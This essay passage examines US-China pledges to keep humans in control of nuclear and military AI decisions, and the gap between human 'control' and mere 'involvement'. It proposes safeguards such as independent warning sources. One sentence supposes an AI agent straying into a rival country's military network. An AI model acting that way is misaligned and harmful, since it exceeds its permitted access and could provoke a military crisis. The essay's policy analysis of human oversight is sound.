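Governments have found it easier to make promises about who decides on nuclear use. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that neither country would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to do so. The Edge Singapore quotes him calling human control over the decision "a good place to start". Scharre and Depp likewise call it a valuable first step.

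Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Washington in September 2026. The White House summarized the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China issued its own summary. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, quotes both. According to both, the two countries will hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents, though the American text uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The quoted passages don't mention nuclear weapons.

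*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China AI channel or what each side would tell the other. One good use would be to report an AI agent that had strayed into the other country's military network. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, which may matter more in a nuclear crisis than the AI channel.

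Rivalry limits how far such talks can go. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. The leaders' disagreement was visible again at their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

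After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding about military AI in a CNBC interview. According to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" made with AI. He also said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would leave out smaller operations. These remarks are only a spoken account of the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

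The November understanding covers more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it requires less. A human in control can refuse to launch, whereas a human who is merely "involved" might only pass on a machine's recommendation. If the two governments have not settled the exact wording, they could later disagree about whether they had promised human control or only human involvement.

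Even a loosely worded promise has some value. If both governments keep their word, neither will build a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own or be able to credibly threaten to let one decide. But neither gave up much, because neither was known to be planning such a machine. The promises also bind only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, and neither can inspect the other's software to check compliance. Even the Soviet Perimeter system left the final decision to an officer in a bunker, so a government could build something similar and still say that a human was in control.

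The pledges protect least against deception. A president who believed false missile tracks could keep full control and still start a war without breaking the 2024 agreement with China. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's article makes the related point that it isn't clear what meaningful human control is when leaders rely on AI assessments or have too little time to do without them. The American *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* went somewhat further than the agreement by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision, as well as for carrying it out. This may not prevent deception, since the false report about the Chinese ship also had a human in the loop.

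A more useful pledge would specify what the human must have before deciding, such as at least one source of warning that doesn't pass through the same software as the others, a label on any assessment that AI helped to write, and enough time to question both. Rivals still couldn't verify compliance, but a country's own fail-safe reviewers could. It would also be a much bigger commitment than the current promises, because a government would have to pay for the independent source and give up some speed.
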